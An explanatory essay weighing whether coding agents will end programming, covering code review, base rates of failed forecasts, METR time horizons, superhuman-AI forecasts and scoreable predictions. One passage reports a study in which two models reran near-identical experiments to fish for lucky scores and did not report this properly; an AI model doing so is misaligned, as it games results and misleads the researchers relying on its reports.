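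Git can combine changes that don't work together. Suppose one agent changes a function to return marks out of 100 instead of out of 10, while another writes a new report that still expects marks out of 10. They edit different lines, so Git merges their work without flagging a conflict, and the report is wrong. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes making agents declare their intended changes before they start, so that a system can detect such clashes early. People may stop typing Git commands and writing commit descriptions, but undoing mistakes and coordinating changes become more important when agents work in parallel.

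Shared libraries save people from rewriting the same code, but they save much less work when agents write the code. Lopopolo's team had its agent write a small tool to limit how many jobs run at once, instead of using a public package. The agent's version worked with the team's monitoring system and had tests covering every line. Ball concluded that open source "in its current form" no longer makes sense.

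That is plausible for small packages, but a shared library can also serve as a common standard. Dix's first experiment was useful because other companies' programs already read Iceberg tables. An agent could have invented a better format in an afternoon, but no other program could have read it. Encryption libraries are also durable, because failures in them can do serious harm.

### Will people still read code?

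Several of these habits depend on whether people will keep reading code. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement on this question among about 70 computing teachers at an online workshop on 28 July 2026. Many began by agreeing that students would read far more code than they wrote. One participant had designed a course on reading code for that reason, but six months later doubted that anyone would need the skill, after a week in which one model wrote code, another reviewed it and the first made the corrections. Another participant had told a model that he would never read a particular project, so it should arrange the code to suit itself.

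Others gave three reasons for continuing to read code. Somebody has to understand important systems if the AI tools stop working. AI may become more expensive once companies stop subsidising it, and people who understand code will then use AI less wastefully. And English is ambiguous, so someone who can't read code can't fully check what a model inferred from a request.

The first two arguments support keeping some experts, as a country keeps some people who can repair old power stations. The third applies more widely. It is strongest where a rare mistake would do a lot of damage, because people can catch common misinterpretations by looking at examples, as the shop manager could. The workshop did not settle the question, and it wasn't a survey of the profession.

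People seem to understand code less well when they haven't written it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of Java themselves and produce another by prompting a model. The researchers then planted faults in both. On average, participants finished searching their own code 20% faster and found 11% more of the faults. Those who had relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task did particularly badly. The tasks were tiny and the model was small, so the gap could be quite different in a large project.

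It could be worse, because nobody can hold a large project in their head after skimming it. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when there was a bug, people on the team couldn't understand the code, so they gave the bug to an AI and reran the tests. This works until the AI can't find the bug. Florian Herrengt, quoted by Willison (2026), imagines a team on its fourth attempt at the same fix, with two people watching Claude explain a system that neither of them understands. A real company can easily get into this position gradually, by accepting changes that nobody has read. How much this matters depends on how often agents get stuck, and they are getting stuck less often.

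### A ranking

The table runs from the habit most likely to look dated to the one least likely to.

| Habit | Why it ranks here | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Typing code | It answers only the need to get a program into the computer, and some programmers have already stopped | High |
| 2. Style rules about layout | Line widths and blank lines suit human eyes; clear names may last because they save agents some reading | Fairly high |
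| 3. Working in terminals and editors | Agents can remember the commands and do the typing, though people still need somewhere to read | Fairly high for commands, speculative for editors |
| 4. Reviewing every line | People can't read as fast as agents write, but someone has to answer for expensive failures | Medium for routine changes, low for critical ones |
| 5. Using shared libraries | Agents can replace small ones cheaply; large ones hold agreements or prevent costly mistakes | Speculative |
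| 6. Architecture chosen for human understanding | Clear boundaries seem to help agents too, though perhaps different ones | Speculative |
| 7. Unit tests | They record what people decided, even if agents write them | Medium |
| 8. Version control | More agents working at once means more changes to combine and undo | Fairly high |

Architecture could change the most, but the direction is unclear. If agents can eventually take in an entire large program at once, they may work well with structures no person could follow. If their small inconsistencies build up, teams will need clearer boundaries between parts of a program than they have now. OpenAI's product was only five months old when Lopopolo described it, and he wrote that the team did not know whether software written entirely by agents would stay coherent over several years.

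## How much should past failed forecasts count against present ones?

People have predicted the end of programmers for more than sixty years, and there are far more programmers now than when the predictions began. A sceptic can use this record to dismiss the latest forecasts without knowing anything about coding agents.

The essay *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* lists several examples of failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1981 a small British company released The Last One, a program that turned menu choices into BASIC code and was supposed to be the last program anyone would need to write. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year, $320 million project to build computers that reasoned in logic and understood something close to ordinary language, but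 ordinary computers overtook them. In September 1987 the Israeli newspaper Maariv called programming "a profession with no future". Its expert cited fourth-generation languages, "artificial-intelligence languages", and American studies that found fewer students choosing computer science. The essay was written by someone who teaches in a computer science department and hears the same argument today.

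### What a base rate gives

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. When it has never happened, people often use the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If *s* of *n* past attempts succeeded, the rule puts the chance that the next one succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 1/(n + 2) if they all failed. The four predictions above, the hope that managers would write COBOL, and Martin's book make six failures, so the rule gives the next forecast a 1/8 chance of coming true.

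The rule starts from complete ignorance about the success rate *p*, treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A run of *n* failures has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which makes high values of *p* implausible. The average of *p*, weighted by that probability, is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This calculation assumes that every forecast has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. It also gives the first forecast a 50% chance, which is high for a 1959 prediction that a profession would end. Another common starting assumption gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1, which lowers the answer after six failures from 1/8 to 1/14.

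The choice of cases matters even more:

| What counts as a case | Record | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six forecasts that programmers would become unnecessary | 0 of 6 | 1/8 for the next forecast |
| Only those that clearly said so (Simon, The Last One, Maariv) | 0 of 3 | 1/5 for the next forecast |
| Ten technologies that supposedly threatened programmers' jobs | 0 of 10 | 1/12 for the next technology |
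| Each year since 1959 | 0 of 67 | 1/69 for the next year, about 13% for the next ten |
| The same six forecasts, read as saying that the programming of the day would fade | 6 of 6 | 7/8 for the next forecast |

The ten technologies come from SmartPlanet's *It's the end of programming as we know it -- again*, whose list runs from CASE tools to no-code. The list also includes cloud services and microservices, which few people expected to replace programmers, so it inflates the number of failures. The six forecasts aren't independent, because four of them date from the 1980s and were prompted by much the same tools. Counting those four as one leaves three failures, which gives a chance of 1/5.

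The last row is based on the essay's claim that the targeted kind of programming faded each time. That is too generous, since Japan's project made nothing fade, but the row shows how much the result depends on which claim is being tested. The sceptic's record is evidence that companies will go on needing programmers, but hardly any evidence that people will go on writing code by hand, which they have mostly stopped doing at the leading AI companies.

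### A limit that earlier tools shared

The main reply to the sceptic is that the earlier tools all failed because a programmer usually had to write the code for any feature a customer wanted that the toolmakers hadn't expected. A coding agent can write that code itself. If that limit caused all six failures and agents don't have it, the failures are weak evidence about how agents will fare.

The sceptic can answer that people in 1987 also thought their tools were different. The essay argues that each wave automated a chore and left people to decide what the program should do. That is less true of agents than of earlier tools. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, explains that AI systems at AI companies now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to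 pursue.

A base rate is only a starting point, which Bayes' rule can update with new evidence. A chance of 1/8 means odds of 1 to 7. The rule multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. If what agents can already do is five times more likely if programmers will soon be unnecessary than if they won't, the odds become 5 to 7, or a chance of about 42%. If it is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 1/8. People who accept the same base rate can therefore still reasonably disagree about the forecast, because they may judge the evidence differently.

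### What would tell the two views apart

Myers, who works for a company that makes coding agents, responded to Amodei's forecast by proposing a test, which is to replace the software on just one mainframe. This is a better test than more AI-written code or higher test scores, which won't settle the argument because both sides expect them. Mainframe software often contains decades of rules that nobody has written down anywhere else, and the business has to keep running during the change.

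Maintaining a large system for a year would be an even better test. Suppose agents take over a company's ordering system. Customers and staff can report problems and ask for changes, but no programmer reads the code, chooses a design or steps in when something breaks. Over the year, the agents would have to handle a new tax rule, a security flaw, a change in a supplier's data format, and conflicting requests.

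| Observation | If companies still need programmers | If agents can replace them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A year of maintenance by agents alone | The company has to call in a programmer | The system works as well as it did the year before |
| Replacing one mainframe's software | Programmers have to recover the unwritten rules | Agents recover them from the data and by questioning staff |
| A small firm wants custom software | It hires a programmer to direct the agents | Its own staff direct them |
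| Programmers' jobs and pay | They hold up as software gets cheaper | They fall while the amount of software grows |

Suppose the sceptic gives the year of maintenance a 5% chance of success by some date, and the other side gives it 60%. A success would multiply the odds that the other side is right by 12, raising a prior probability of 1/8 to about 63%. A failure would lower that 1/8 to about 6%.

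### Measuring tasks in human hours

Nobody has published a test that long, so forecasters mostly rely on shorter ones. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon, the curve has the form

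chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *h* is 27 hours and *k* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks of just under 7 hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

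According to METR's latest figures, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### From 27 hours to a working year

A full-time programmer works about 2,000 hours a year. To reach that from 27 hours, the horizon would have to grow about 74-fold, which takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until autumn 2028.

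The date depends mostly on the doubling time. METR's older estimate was seven months, which would postpone a 2,000-hour horizon to the summer of 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, forecast that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a sizeable share of their computing for reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises and is rewarded for success). By November progress hadn't slowed. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, the same rate the essay had reported.

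Errors in the starting figure matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible mistakes in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That would move the forecast date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Extrapolation has worked reasonably well over one year. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure was 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

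But that forecast covered a little over two doublings, and the extrapolation to a working year covers six. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows how hard the step from 27 hours to 2,000 is, and timing one person on one 2,000-hour task would take a working year.

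A 2,000-hour task also differs from a year in a programmer's job. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so fixing 2,000 one-hour bugs counts as 2,000 one-hour tasks. Much of a programmer's year consists of such short tasks, so an agent might do most of the job well before its horizon reaches 2,000 hours. On the other hand, METR's testers start each task knowing nothing about the project, while a programmer who has spent years at a company knows why its software works as it does.

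### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

A 50% success rate is very useful when a computer can check the result. If three attempts are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works, and running the tests can show which. But tests can't show which of three plausible designs is best for the school's program that warns teachers about struggling pupils.

AI companies can also train models more easily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

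METR has started testing judgement too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But newer models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, so judgement was improving.

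AI agents do much worse on real work than a 27-hour horizon suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. If the horizon on this work is about three hours, it is a ninth of METR's 27 hours, which puts real work about 11 months behind at 3.6 months per doubling. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

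Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger gap at 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months, and Naam argues that it is growing. But the 80% figure is very sensitive to bad tasks. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible or too vague to complete, no model can reach 80% reliability.

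### The forecast of superhuman AI in 2027

The boldest recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By its definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would beat top experts at virtually every task, which would make it able to do any programmer's job.

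Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. Faster progress produces better AI, which can speed up progress further, so a large speedup now makes their forecast dates for later milestones much earlier.

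They checked this with several simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but several depend on figures from Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by only 1.3 times. If 80% of that came from AI, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.2 times, far less than 1.7.

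The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone is weaker than it sounds, because such a company could still want to keep its engineers. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. So the scenario was too fast at first, and the group's later forecasts were too slow.

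Someone who starts from the yearly base rate of 1/69 would need very strong evidence to accept a 35–65% chance in little more than a year. AI's achievements so far would have to be about 37 to 126 times more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. That is a good reason to doubt the forecast for anyone who thinks the base rate applies, but not for someone who thinks the limit behind that rate no longer applies to agents.

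### An attempt to have AI invent something

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) provides the best direct evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving soon. Owen and Bye asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI, and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

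GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and neither reported this properly. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training but still couldn't match its results.

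This was only one invention, and Owen and Bye called recent progress exceptionally fast. It is also compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments that people devise. But a company could not replace its researchers with systems that have few good ideas and exaggerate their results.

### Who benefits from each forecast

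AI companies profit when customers and investors expect a lot. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with those words. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Three days later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, the company's own data showed agents completing fewer than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. Both statements can be true, because an agent may be able to do a task without doing it reliably, but the announcement gave a much rosier impression than the data did.

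The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, but it wants companies to pause or slow development, and forecasts that change will come soon make that seem more urgent. Programmers and computing teachers have an incentive to doubt such forecasts, because programmers' skills would lose value if the forecasts were right, and teachers need students. Myers admits he wants his friends to keep their jobs, but rejects the idea that every engineering objection is an attempt to protect them.

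A forecaster's incentive is a reason to check the forecast, but not to reject it. People deserve more trust when they speak against their own interests, as OpenAI did when it published its agents' failures and Myers did when he questioned what products like his company's could do. They also deserve more trust when they would lose something by being wrong.

### Three forecasts that somebody could score

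OpenAI also expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but there is no agreed way to decide whether that forecast came true. The forecasts below have agreed criteria, and each tests a different claim about the end of programming. The probabilities are rough judgements from the evidence so far.

| | People stop writing code | People stop maintaining code | Companies stop needing programmers |
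| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | Professional software developers in the US | Systems of at least 500,000 lines that serve at least 1,000 users, at companies that don't develop AI models | US software developers and computer programmers, counted together |
| Measure | Median share of merged lines that developers typed themselves in the past month | Whether agents maintain a system for 12 months while no person reads or edits its code | Number employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics |
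| Date | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2029 | May 2030 estimate |
| Counts as true if | The median is below 10% in a survey of at least 1,000 developers, chosen whether or not they use AI | An outside auditor confirms at least one case from the change history, with no more serious failures than in the previous year | The number is less than half the May 2025 estimate |
| Probability | 80% | 50% | 15% |

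If nobody runs a suitable survey, the first forecast is void rather than false. If there are several surveys, the result of the largest one counts. The second forecast requires only one successful system, so it tests whether such a system is possible, not whether such systems are common. An outside auditor matters because a company that sells agents, or has just dismissed its programmers, would have good reason to overlook a few times when a person had to rescue the system.

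The third forecast combines two occupations so that a change of job title can't affect the result. If the bureau changes its categories, the comparison should use the bureau's own table matching old occupations to new ones. Because each estimate uses three years of responses, the May 2030 figure would show only part of a fall that began in 2029.
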